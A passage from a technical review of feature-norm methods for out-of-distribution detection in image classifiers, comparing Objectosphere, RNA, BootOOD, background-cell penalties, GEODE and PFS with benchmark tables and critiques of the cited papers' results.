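| Probabilities | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| J_E | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Norm term | 0.1 × (5 − 3)² = 0.40 | 0.1 × 2.5² = 0.63 | 0.1 × 4.24² = 1.80 |
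| Total loss J_R | 0.45 | 1.35 | 2.49 |

Outlier B shows why the norm term is needed. Its probabilities are already flat, so J_E can't fall further, yet its feature vector is longer than the familiar image's. Dhamija and colleagues prove that if the last layer has no bias, the full loss for an outlier has only one minimum, at h = 0. With a bias b, the logits at h = 0 equal b, so the probabilities there are flat only if all entries of b are equal.

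In practice, probabilities can also be flat when the feature vectors are not short. Abrahao tested PFS, a method that trains on outliers and moves their features into directions that don't affect W's output. On CIFAR-10, its near-OOD AUROC was 93.75% with the softmax confidence but 14.38% with the KNN score, which is far worse than chance.

The minimum norm ξ also discourages the rescaling that weakens a plain penalty, because shrinking all the features would push familiar images below ξ.

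A common alternative is to add a background class for all unfamiliar inputs. Dhamija and colleagues object that this forces the features of all outliers into one region, even when an outlier closely resembles a known class. Training outliers to have a small norm instead lets them keep the direction of a known class. But they still end up close together near the origin. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) points out that this makes it hard to tell unknown classes apart later, for example when adding one of them to the classifier.

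### Objectosphere's experiments

Since the loss separates the norms, Dhamija and colleagues also tried scoring images by multiplying the softmax confidence by the feature norm. The familiar image in the example has a confidence of about 0.95 and a norm of 3, so it scores 2.86, while outlier A scores 1.56 and outlier B 2.12. The product is most useful when confidences are all close to 1. For example, two images with a confidence of 0.99 and norms of 8 and 2 score 7.9 and 2.0.

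Their first experiment used LeNet++, a small network with only two features. It learned to classify MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as the training outliers. The average norms on test digits and on unknown test images were:

| Training | ID norm | OOD norm | Separability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no outliers | 94.90 | 32.27 | 2.9 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 50.14 | 1.50 | 33 |
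| Objectosphere | 76.80 | 2.19 | 35 |

Nearly all of the increase in the ratio comes from training for flat probabilities, even though that loss doesn't mention the norm.

A second experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The broad categories of CIFAR-100 were split in half, one half for training outliers and the other for testing. The table gives the share of familiar images that the network both accepts and classifies correctly, at the threshold that accepts 1% of the unfamiliar ones:

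| Familiar data | Test outliers | Cross-entropy | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere | Objectosphere, confidence × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% | – |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% | – |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 43.3% |
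| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |

On digits, the outliers bring a large improvement and the norm term adds less than one point. NotMNIST consists of letters in various typefaces, so its images are the same kind as the training outliers. The norm matters more on CIFAR-10, where using it in the score adds about 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 on house numbers. On house numbers, training for flat probabilities alone did worse than training without outliers.

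The method needs values for both ξ and λ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing them by training with half of the outlier classes and testing on the other half, which adds work. Other researchers have since used the loss for face recognition, in *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023), and for identifying amino acids from the light they scatter, in *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021). In the amino acid study, the loss produced 89% fewer inconclusive results than the Entropic Open-Set loss.

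Most later work dropped the norm term. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly across classes on a large and varied set of outliers. This approach, known as outlier exposure, became standard. On a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it cut FPR95 from 28.4% to 14.0%. Shen, Fang and colleagues note in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) that research on outlier exposure still concentrates on logits and leaves much of the information in the features unused.

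### Representation Norm Amplification

Shin and Chung (2024) returned to feature norm in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning* because outlier exposure works poorly when many classes are rare. Their unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 has 12,406 training images, with 100 times as many in the largest class as in the smallest. Images from a rare class can resemble outliers to the network, so training it to be less confident on outliers also lowers its confidence on those images.

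Logit adjustment, a standard remedy for rare classes, pulls the other way. During training it adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data, π_c, to that class's logit:

L_LA = log Σ_c exp(z_c + log π_c) − (z_y + log π_y)

The logit for a class with 1% of the images starts 2.3 below the logit for a class with 10%, so the network has to learn larger raw logits for the rarer class. At test time the offset is removed, which favours the rare class.

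Representation Norm Amplification (RNA) avoids the conflict by using the logits to classify and the feature norm to detect. For each familiar image, the loss is

L = L_LA − λ log(1 + ‖g(h)‖)

with λ = 0.5, where g is a small two-layer network used only in training. The second term rewards longer vectors, but ever more weakly. Its slope has size λ/(1 + ‖g(h)‖), so growing from 4 to 9 lowers the loss exactly as much as growing from 49 to 99. Unlike Objectosphere, it has no target length at which the reward stops.

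Each training batch contains as many outliers as familiar images, but the loss has no term for the outliers. They affect training through batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch average from each feature and divides by the feature's spread. A ReLU then sets everything below the average to zero. Suppose a feature has values of 6 and 8 on two familiar images. If they were the whole batch, the average would be 7 and the feature would stay active on only one of them. Adding two outliers with values of 1 and 3 lowers the average to 4.5, so the feature stays active on both familiar images and drops to zero on both outliers. The network can therefore lengthen the vectors of familiar images by strengthening features that outliers lack.

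In the trained network, about two thirds of the features were active on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 2–4% on images of house numbers. The average feature norm was 43.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on house numbers, a separability ratio of 65.

Shin and Chung compared RNA with methods designed for only one of the two goals, using house numbers as the OOD images. FPR95 here counts OOD images as positive, so it measures wrongly rejected familiar images:

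| Training | FPR95, all classes | FPR95, rarest third | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rarest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.5% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 51.3% |
| Outlier exposure (for detection) | 15.7% | 25.6% | 74.9% | 57.6% |
| Logit adjustment (for rare classes) | 52.6% | 66.0% | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| Both combined | 17.9% | 28.5% | 75.3% | 57.9% |
| RNA | 10.9% | 15.3% | 78.7% | 66.9% |

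The combination detects slightly worse than outlier exposure and classifies worse than logit adjustment. RNA beats each of them at its own goal.

Averaged over six OOD sets, AUROC was 72.68% for ordinary training with the softmax confidence, 89.69% for outlier exposure and 92.90% for RNA. Most of RNA's advantage comes from the training rather than the detection score, since RNA-trained networks reach 91.73% with the softmax confidence. Outlier exposure also raised the AUROC of the norm as a detector from 70.98% to 86.63%. This agrees with the digit experiment, where training for flat probabilities also shortened the vectors.

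RNA is weaker on near-OOD images. With an unbalanced CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 58.04%, below the 60.42% of ordinary training with the softmax confidence. Shin and Chung suggest that a photograph of a dog activates features of foxes, raccoons and otters, which are all CIFAR-100 classes. This spreads the probability over several classes, so confidence is low even though the norm is large. RNA also scored below outlier exposure on a balanced CIFAR-100, with 81.79% against 84.56%.

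### Lengthening familiar vectors or shortening outliers

Shin and Chung also tried a loss that shortens the outliers' vectors, as Objectosphere does. On the unbalanced CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Effect of the norm term | ID norm | OOD norm | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens outliers | 28.84 | 14.55 | 82.68% |
| Shortens outliers and lengthens familiar vectors | 43.65 | 13.14 | 84.03% |
| Lengthens familiar vectors (RNA) | 43.79 | 0.67 | 92.90% |

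They conclude that RNA is more effective than reducing outlier norms directly. But their shortening term penalises ‖g(h)‖ instead of ‖h‖, and they note that the network can lower this penalty by moving outliers into directions that g ignores. Objectosphere penalises ‖h‖ itself, which leaves no such directions. The experiment is therefore evidence against penalising the output of g, but not against Objectosphere.

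RNA depends on outliers. Without any, AUROC was 75.57%. It fell to 67.75% with 300 outliers, then rose to 91.10% with 3,000 and 92.90% with 30,000. Increasing the number to 300,000 made no difference. Using small crops of the training images as simple synthetic outliers gave 83.57%.

### When the training outliers are the wrong ones

A user rarely knows what unfamiliar inputs a classifier will receive. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults from the sounds of industrial machines. Recordings of working machines are easy to collect, but faults are infrequent, so it is hard to collect a varied set of recordings of faults.

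The choice of outliers can determine whether the training works. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with letters as outliers was also robust to CIFAR photographs, but one trained with CIFAR photographs was not robust to letters. Letters resemble digits, so rejecting them requires a tighter boundary around the digits, which also excludes photographs. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), artificially generated near-OOD images similarly helped most as training outliers, followed by CIFAR-100 and then house numbers, though all three were better than no outliers.

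Training on harder outliers doesn't guarantee protection against all easier ones, however. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds that outlier exposure improves detection on most test sets of new classes but not on MNIST, probably because digits look so different from natural photographs. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on parts of ImageNet with the Entropic Open-Set loss. The loss improved almost every scoring method they tried, but most methods still did poorly on new outlier classes, though they did well on those used in training.

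Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trace much of the success of outlier exposure to test outliers that resemble the training ones. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and the softmax confidence, it raised average AUROC from 93.41% to 98.57%. The training outliers, 300,000 random web images, overlapped with the test outliers in feature space. For larger datasets, Wang and colleagues used either scenes from Places or a collection of 15 million web photographs, YFCC15M, and found less overlap. AUROC on new classes, with the maximum logit as the score, was:

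| Classifier | New classes | No outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Easy | 80.28% | 82.42% | 79.37% |
| ImageNet | Hard | 75.05% | 75.58% | 72.55% |
| Bird species | Easy | 88.29% | 79.16% | 75.19% |
| Bird species | Hard | 79.33% | 73.83% | 70.28% |

Using Places as the outlier set helped slightly on ImageNet, but both outlier sets made the bird classifier considerably worse, because a photograph of a kitchen is a poor substitute for one of an unknown bird. The larger set did worse in every row, so size doesn't make up for a poor match.

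These results are for outlier exposure rather than norm targets, but in principle RNA could also be sensitive to the choice of outliers. Its ImageNet experiment can't show whether it is, because Shin and Chung took the training and test outliers from different classes of the same larger collection. On the unbalanced CIFAR-10, they also tried a small version of ImageNet as the outlier set. RNA's AUROC barely changed, from 92.90% to 92.53%, while outlier exposure rose from 89.69% to 92.29%. RNA was less sensitive to the choice, but its lead shrank from 3.21 percentage points to 0.24 with the new set.

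### Outliers near the class boundaries

Abrahao argues that outlier exposure works by adjusting the boundaries around the known classes, not by covering the range of possible unfamiliar inputs. To test this, Abrahao sorted 29,850 outliers by the cosine between each feature vector and the nearest CIFAR-10 class mean, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group separately:

| Outliers used | Cosine | Number | Near-OOD AUROC | FPR95 |
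|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 88.03% | 48.18% |
| Moderately similar | 0.5–0.7 | 1,289 | 88.82% | 38.83% |
| Similar | 0.7–0.85 | 15,526 | 93.99% | 23.96% |
| Most similar | 0.85–1 | 13,035 | 94.45% | 20.36% |
| All | 0.5–1 | 29,850 | 94.14% | 19.65% |

The most similar outliers alone did as well as the full set. The 15,526 outliers in the next most similar group did nearly as well, so the experiment doesn't support Abrahao's statement that the most similar ones drive almost all of the gain.

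The moderately similar group did much worse, but it was less than a tenth the size of the others. Abrahao acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from that of sample size. In Shin and Chung's experiments, cutting the outliers from 3,000 to 300 ruined detection, so this group's 1,289 may be too few. Classification accuracy also fell to 87.93% in this group, from 95.22% without outliers, which suggests something else went wrong in training. A fairer test would use 1,289 images from each group. None of the outliers had a cosine below 0.5, so the experiment didn't test very distant ones.

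Abrahao's other evidence is that outliers and near-OOD test images have almost the same average norm (0.833 and 0.836 times the training norm) and average cosine (0.714 and 0.719) in an ordinary network. The outliers' cosine of 0.714 conflicts with the table, where the group sizes imply an average of at least 0.757. The two analyses must have measured the cosine differently, perhaps by centring the features in only one of them.

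The match may also partly reflect a common source. The outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes, and one of the two near-OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet, is also a subset of ImageNet. The classes don't overlap, but the photographs have a similar style. Abrahao shows how much this can matter with a CIFAR-100 classifier, scored by softmax confidence:

| Training outliers | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | Average |
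|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.56% | 80.86% | 79.21% |
| 597 ImageNet classes | 77.38% | 99.92% | 88.65% |
| Places365 | 75.05% | 95.20% | 85.13% |

The two test results average 88.65%, although Abrahao reports 87.09%. Either way, the whole improvement comes from Tiny ImageNet, since training with outliers made detection slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Abrahao estimates that the overlap inflates the near-OOD average by about 11 points.

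Replacing the outliers with Places365 scenes removed only about a quarter of the gain on Tiny ImageNet, so the gain can't come entirely from the original outliers and the test images both being drawn from ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from one older collection of tiny images, while Tiny ImageNet and Places365 do not. The network may therefore have learned to recognise the look of images from other collections, which would help on Tiny ImageNet but not on new objects photographed and resized like its own training data.

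## Teaching small norms with synthetic outliers

Because suitable outliers can be hard to find, three recent methods make them from the training images. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) mixes the features of images from different classes. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes features from the background of each image. GEODE (Abrahao) shuffles features between images. All three use features the network has already computed, so making the outliers takes little extra computation.

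### Making an outlier from familiar images

To mix the feature vectors of two images from different classes, BootOOD uses a random number a between 0 and 1:

h_ood = a·h_i + (1 − a)·h_j

GEODE treats each feature separately. The first feature of an outlier comes from one random image in the training batch, the second from another, and so on. Each number is realistic by itself, but the combination usually fits no class. For example, suppose a batch contains a cat with features (3, 2, 0, 0) and a truck with features (0, 0, 3, 2):

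| Vector | Features | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 3.61 |
| Truck | (0, 0, 3, 2) | 3.61 |
| Equal mixture | (1.5, 1, 1.5, 1) | 2.55 |
| One shuffled vector | (3, 0, 3, 0) | 4.24 |
| The other shuffled vector | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 2.83 |

Mixing shortens the vectors. Under complete neural collapse, all class means are the same distance m from the average of all features. Wang and colleagues show that a mixture of two class means is closer to that average. With C classes, its distance is

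m · √(1 − 2a(1 − a) · C/(C − 1))

For ten classes, this is 0.67m for an equal mixture and 0.89m for a 9:1 mixture. Shuffling only moves numbers around, so the total squared norm stays the same, at 26 in the example.

The background method uses the feature vectors that a convolutional network computes for each cell of a grid over the image, before averaging them to get h. Ye and colleagues pass each cell's vector through the last layer separately and count the cell as background if the probability of the image's correct class is below a threshold. The threshold is the probability of guessing the class correctly at random, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Since nobody labels the background by hand, some of these cells may show parts of the object that the network fails to recognise.

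Abrahao compared mixed and shuffled vectors with real ones in an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, measuring each norm from the average of all features:

| Source | Norm, relative to training images | Cosine with nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Near-OOD images | 0.836 | 0.719 |
| Far-OOD images | 0.761 | 0.699 |
| Mixed features | 0.859 | 0.906 |
| Shuffled features | 1.100 | 0.096 |

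Mixed features have about the right norm for near-OOD images but align too closely with one class. Shuffled features have norms that are too large and don't align with any class. Wang and colleagues also tried shuffling and found that it helped more on far-OOD than on near-OOD images.

### BootOOD's radius head

BootOOD first trains the classifier normally until the features have collapsed towards their class means, which takes about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. During training, it also keeps running estimates of the average feature vector μ and the average distance r between familiar features and μ.

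The second phase adds mixed features and a radius head, a small extra network that takes these features as input. On CIFAR-100 it has four outputs, one for each of four target distances from μ, all smaller than r. For each mixed vector h̃, training picks one target ρ_s at random and adds three losses:

- cross-entropy on the radius head, which has to identify the chosen target
- the squared error (‖h̃ − μ‖ − ρ_s)²
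- the average absolute cosine between h̃ and the rows of W.

The radius head is meant to keep the outliers from affecting the classifier. In outlier exposure, the last layer has to separate the known classes and also give flat probabilities on outliers. In BootOOD, the last layer learns only from familiar images, because the radius head handles the outliers and the cosine loss treats W as fixed. Wang and colleagues discard the radius head after training.

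The classifier is only partly shielded from the outlier losses, because they still change the earlier layers it uses. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight of these losses from 0.1 to 0.5 on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell by 1.26%. They suggest that the stronger losses contracted the familiar features too much and disturbed the directions the classifier uses.

The published equations don't fully explain how the method shortens features. They scale the mixed vector to length 1 before measuring its distance from μ, so doubling the original vector would not change the loss. The accompanying text instead describes measuring the distance from the unscaled vector, which may be what the experiments did. The radius head can't predict its target from the vector because the target is random, so with four targets its average loss can't fall below log 4, or 1.39. For the squared error, random targets have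 the same average effect as one target at their mean, so if the targets were 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best distance would be 2.5.

The radius losses seem to matter. Removing them lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, compared with 2.6% for skipping the first phase and 0.7% for dropping the cosine loss.

### BootOOD's detection results

Wang and colleagues tested five scores on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, with a ResNet-18 and three seeds. The AUROCs were:

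| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (MSP) | 89.17% | 82.31% | **84.16%** |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 88.32% | **83.09%** | 82.95% |
| Energy | 87.65% | 81.98% | 80.79% |
| ReAct | 87.01% | 81.95% | 81.18% |
| Feature norm | **92.40%** | 43.09% | 74.75% |

The headline result for each dataset is the figure in bold, which comes from a different score each time. Wang and colleagues say they chose the score using only familiar validation images, but which score best separates familiar from unfamiliar images can't be determined from those images alone. The chosen score also had the highest test AUROC of the five on all three datasets, so the headline figures are probably somewhat too high.

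When both were scored with the MSP, BootOOD beat ordinary training by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100, its best result was 1.5 points higher than that of the maximum logit after ordinary training. Some of these gains may come from longer training, since BootOOD starts from networks that are already trained. Longer ordinary training improved detection on CIFAR-100 in Abrahao's experiments.

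The feature norm's AUROC of 43.09% on CIFAR-100 is worse than chance, which is surprising for a method meant to separate norms. It also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' own CIFAR-100 plot, which they say shows familiar features as longer than OOD features, with "only a narrow overlap". The plot may include far-OOD images or use a different version of the norm.

The comparisons with other trained methods also need caution. Wang and colleagues' LogitNorm network scored only 65.64% on CIFAR-10, far below the results from Ding and colleagues and from Abrahao. It classified only 59.56% of familiar images correctly, so its training had evidently failed. BootOOD's 92.40% is good for a method that uses no real outliers, but ELogitNorm did slightly better on the same benchmark with the MSP alone.

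### Shrinking the background

Ye and colleagues start from a trained network and fine-tune it for 30 epochs on CIFAR or 10 on ImageNet-100. They add a penalty to cross-entropy for each background cell with feature vector z_j:

max(‖z_j‖ − μ, 0)

Here μ is a margin rather than a mean, set to 1 for CIFAR-10, 2 for CIFAR-100 and 3 for ImageNet-100. With a margin of 2, a background cell with norm 5 adds a penalty of 3, and one with norm 1.5 adds nothing.

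Unlike a plain penalty on the feature norm, this exempts cells in which the network recognises the object. An image's feature vector is the average of its cells' vectors, so its norm can't exceed the average of their norms. If an unfamiliar image consists entirely of background-like cells with norms below the margin, its feature norm is also below the margin. A familiar image can still have a large feature norm. With a margin of 1 and a grid of four cells, four background cells give a norm of at most 1. Replacing one of them with an object cell of norm 12 gives a norm of at least (12 − 3)/4 = 2.25.

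On ImageNet-100, fine-tuning with this method clearly lowered the feature norms of real OOD images, although the network had seen none of them in training. The norms fell in all four image sets that Ye and colleagues plot: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures.

Detection improved with every score they tried. The table gives average AUROC before and after fine-tuning, with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100:

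| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.09% → 96.61% | 79.25% → 88.16% | 84.60% → 91.72% |
| Energy | 93.17% → 97.25% | 83.64% → 92.11% | 88.20% → 93.68% |
| ODIN | 89.64% → 97.42% | 83.44% → 92.32% | 89.78% → 94.04% |
| ReAct | 93.29% → 97.30% | 88.30% → 92.31% | 90.45% → 93.97% |
| FeatureNorm | 93.10% → 96.25% | 80.12% → 89.57% | 83.80% → 85.66% |

FeatureNorm scores an image by the norm of a whole feature map. In the same comparison, LogitNorm reached 96.93% on CIFAR-10, 82.70% on CIFAR-100 and 92.37% on ImageNet-100, so the background method has a large advantage only on CIFAR-100.

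Ye and colleagues explain the results by the backgrounds that familiar and OOD images share, such as branches and flowers. This explanation fits the ImageNet-100 results fairly well. With ReAct, FPR95 fell from 47.55% to 25.93% on SUN, one of the scene collections, but rose from 30.60% to 34.62% on the plants and animals. The pattern was different on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell from 43.10% to 10.47% on house numbers, which share little background with the training images, and only from 70.80% to 69.90% on Places365 scenes. There, the penalty may more generally restrain features that don't belong to the correct class.

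The six CIFAR test sets are the ones Wei and colleagues used, so none is near-OOD. Near-OOD images would be a harder test. An image of an unknown animal on a familiar lawn, for example, contains an object as well as a background, and the penalty does not directly push the object's cells towards small norms.

### GEODE's uniform penalty

Abrahao first tried the simplest loss for shuffled outliers, which pushes every one of them towards zero norm:

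L_uniform = average of ‖h_ood‖²

On the CIFAR-10 near-OOD sets, the uniform penalty raised the MSP's AUROC by 3.80 points and the energy score's by 3.79, but lowered KNN's by 0.30. Abrahao lists scores based on the norm or on Euclidean distance as "Broken", without giving figures. This is puzzling because a plot in the same paper shows a gap of 0.81 between the average ID and near-OOD norms with the uniform penalty, compared with 0.32 after ordinary training, and a wider gap would normally make the norm a better score. On CIFAR-100, MSP, energy and KNN all did slightly worse with the uniform penalty than after ordinary training.

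Abrahao attributes the conflict to moving outliers toward the origin, which shrinks their logits and so helps the MSP and energy score, but distorts the distances that KNN measures. The distortion isn't necessarily harmful, though. Suppose a class mean has length 6 and an outlier has length 5, with a cosine of 0.72 between them. They are 4.2 apart. Shrinking the outlier to length 1 increases the distance to 5.3, so a KNN score on raw features would rate it as less familiar. If the score scales every vector to length 1, shrinking makes no difference. KNN's small drop in performance therefore probably comes from other changes to the features during training.

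The uniform penalty also has less to do with outliers than it seems. Every entry of a shuffled vector is a random entry from a real one, so for a batch of B images

E‖h_ood‖² = (1/B) Σ_i ‖h_i‖²

On average, the penalty on shuffled outliers equals a plain squared penalty on the features of familiar images, and shuffling only adds noise. Regmi and colleagues found that a weaker plain penalty made AUROC slightly worse. Comparing the shuffled penalty with a plain one of the same strength would show whether shuffling contributes anything.

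### The adaptive target

GEODE replaces the zero target with one that depends on the outlier's direction:

t = s² · α · r

Here s is the cosine between the outlier and the nearest class mean, r is the running average norm of familiar features, and α is a constant, usually 0.2. The loss is the squared difference between the outlier's norm and t. For r = 6 and an outlier with norm 6:

| Cosine s | Target t | Adaptive loss | Uniform loss |
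|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.972 | 25.3 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.012 | 35.9 | 36 |

Under the adaptive loss, an outlier that points towards a class keeps a little of its length, while one that points away from every class should shrink almost to zero. Shuffled vectors had an average cosine of 0.096, so for most of them the adaptive loss is almost the same as the uniform loss.

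Real outliers had feature norms about as large as those of near-OOD images, but the formula sets a target norm of only 0.10r for a vector with the real outliers' average cosine. This doesn't support Abrahao's description of the target as moving shuffled outliers to where real outliers lie in feature space.

An optional second term lengthens familiar features. For each familiar image it adds

0.5 · max(0, r − ‖h‖)²

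When r = 6, a familiar input's feature vector adds 0.5 to the loss if its length is 5 and nothing if its length is 7. As the short vectors grow, r rises, so the term keeps pushing the average length up.

The changes in near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, relative to ordinary training, were:

| Loss | MSP | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | +3.80 | +3.79 | −0.30 |
| Adaptive target | +1.39 | +2.25 | +0.47 |
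| Adaptive target and longer ID features | +2.27 | +4.72 | −1.60 |

The adaptive target alone is the only version that improves all three scores. But Abrahao's main CIFAR-10 results use the version with longer ID features, which loses more on KNN than the uniform penalty does and gains less on the MSP. It does have a higher energy score, and norm-based scores work with it. Across all seven scores Abrahao tested, this version's AUROC ranged from 89.0% to 92.3%.

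On a larger network, WRN-28-10, the adaptive target alone hardly helped, raising MSP by 0.23 points, energy by 0.67 and KNN by 0.04. Adding the term that pushes for longer ID features brought the total changes to +2.18, +4.51 and −0.18. Abrahao calls the adaptive target the more durable part of the method, but on this network the other term produced most of the improvement in MSP and energy.

The trained features are also far from their targets. In a ResNet-18 trained with the adaptive target alone and α = 0.5, familiar features had an average norm of 5.80. Shuffled vectors must have been about as long, but no target could exceed 2.90, half that average. Real near-OOD images had an average norm of 5.06, so the separability ratio was 1.15, compared with 1.05 after ordinary training. GEODE changes the norms much less than its targets require. It is unclear why training didn't shrink the features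 further, since this term has full weight in the published loss.

The number of outliers also matters. Abrahao normally makes one shuffled vector for every 20 images. Making one per image gave an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 87.91% with the MSP and 89.85% with KNN, both slightly lower than with ordinary training.

### How large GEODE's gains are

On CIFAR-100, GEODE uses only the adaptive target, because the push for longer features badly damaged detection. The fairest comparison is with ordinary training for the same number of epochs. Near-OOD AUROC with a ResNet-18 was:

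| Epochs | Training | MSP | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Ordinary | 81.15% | 81.66% | 80.88% |
| 200 | GEODE | 80.43% | 81.19% | 80.71% |
| 400 | Ordinary | 81.69% | 82.03% | 81.31% |
| 400 | GEODE | 81.85% | 82.25% | 81.37% |

At 400 epochs the gains are about 0.2 points or less, which is within the variation between seeds. At 200 epochs GEODE is worse than ordinary training on all three scores, contrary to Abrahao's statement that it is better at every matched epoch count. The gains for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 are somewhat larger, at 0.88, 0.66 and 0.30 points.

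GEODE is a single-author preprint, and some of its figures differ between tables. For ordinary training on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, one table gives AUROCs of 79.38% for energy and 77.75% for KNN, and another gives 80.81% and 80.30%. The results for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, listed under 200 epochs, match the ones Zhang and colleagues published for the benchmark's own networks to two decimals. If Abrahao took them from there, the training schedules may differ.

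GEODE's gain on far-OOD images also depends on the baseline. Abrahao reports that GEODE raised KNN's far-OOD AUROC from 91.02% to 93.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.45% to 83.94% on CIFAR-100. But Wang and colleagues report 93.11% and 82.79% for KNN after ordinary training. Compared with those figures, GEODE gains nothing on CIFAR-10 and about one point on CIFAR-100.

T2FNorm is missing from GEODE's main comparison because Abrahao treats it as the same kind of method as LogitNorm. The omission is significant because T2FNorm's near-OOD AUROC with the MSP is 92.9%, higher than GEODE's 90.30%, though the two results are perhaps not from identical test images.

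### PFS and directions the classifier ignores

PFS doesn't need to shorten outliers, because it moves them into directions that the last layer ignores. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tune a classifier on real outliers with outlier exposure and an added separation loss:

L_sep = (1/C) Σ_c |cos(h_ood, w_c)|

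This loss is zero when the outlier is at right angles to every row of W. BootOOD's cosine loss has the same form. Another term aligns each familiar vector with the row for its class.

In Wu and colleagues' tests with a WRN-40-2, the two terms together lowered average FPR95 from 3.36% to 2.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.77% to 29.47% on CIFAR-100, compared with outlier exposure alone. On a network with only 64 features for 100 classes, the improvement was only two points. When there are more classes than features, the rows of W can cover every direction in feature space, leaving none free for the outliers.

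A small example explains the MSP's AUROC of 93.75% in Abrahao's reimplementation of PFS. Suppose a network has three features and two classes, and the rows of its weight matrix W are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A familiar image with features (5, 0, 0) has logits of 5 and 0 and a top probability of 0.993. An outlier with features (0, 0, 5) has the same norm, but both of its logits are zero, so each class gets a probability of 0.5.

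To explain KNN's 14.38%, Abrahao uses Pythagoras' theorem. If familiar vectors lie entirely in directions the classifier uses and outliers lie entirely in directions it ignores, the two are always at right angles. Their distance is then

√(r_ID² + r_OOD²)

where r_ID and r_OOD are their norms. An outlier is equally far from every class, so its distances no longer show which class it resembles. The trained network came close to this for OOD images. Only 7.3% of their squared feature length lay in directions the classifier uses, compared with 65.3% after ordinary training.

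But equal distances alone can't produce an AUROC of 14.38%. KNN works as long as unfamiliar images are farther from the training images than familiar ones are. In the three-feature example, the outlier is 7.07 from the familiar image, while another familiar image at (4.8, 0.5, 0) is only 0.54 away, so KNN would work perfectly. At the average norms in Abrahao's network, 4.51 for familiar images and 3.55 for OOD images, the formula gives a distance of 5.7. The familiar images would have to be spread out more widely than that for the ranking to reverse.

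The theorem's assumptions hold only partly, which may be why KNN fails. About 39% of the squared length of familiar vectors also lay in the ignored directions, where cross-entropy doesn't keep a class together. Familiar images could be scattered there, and outliers could be closer to some of them than the formula implies. Abrahao acknowledges that the result depends on how tightly each class clusters, but doesn't report this for the PFS network.

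In Wu and colleagues' PFS network, familiar images were on average 1.47 from their class mean and unfamiliar images 6.18, compared with 2.31 and 3.08 after ordinary training. KNN should work well with such a wide gap, so its failure may be specific to Abrahao's reimplementation or to near-OOD images. It occurred on both CIFAR datasets, though, with an AUROC of 19.84% on CIFAR-100.

### Logit scores against distance scores

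Abrahao's other CIFAR-10 results show a milder version of the same conflict. Near-OOD AUROC was:

| Training | MSP | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.03% | 87.58% | 90.64% |
| LogitNorm | 89.74% | 91.04% | 89.68% |
| GEODE | 90.30% | 92.30% | 89.04% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 93.44% | 88.93% |
| CIDER | 78.35% | 89.83% | 91.68% |
| Outlier exposure with GEODE | 95.02% | 95.28% | 94.79% |

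LogitNorm, GEODE and outlier exposure all improve the logit scores but slightly worsen KNN. CIDER, which trains the features by comparing images with one another, improves KNN but worsens the MSP. Logit scores depend only on the part of the feature vector that W uses, whereas KNN depends on all of it, so a loss can easily improve one and worsen the other.

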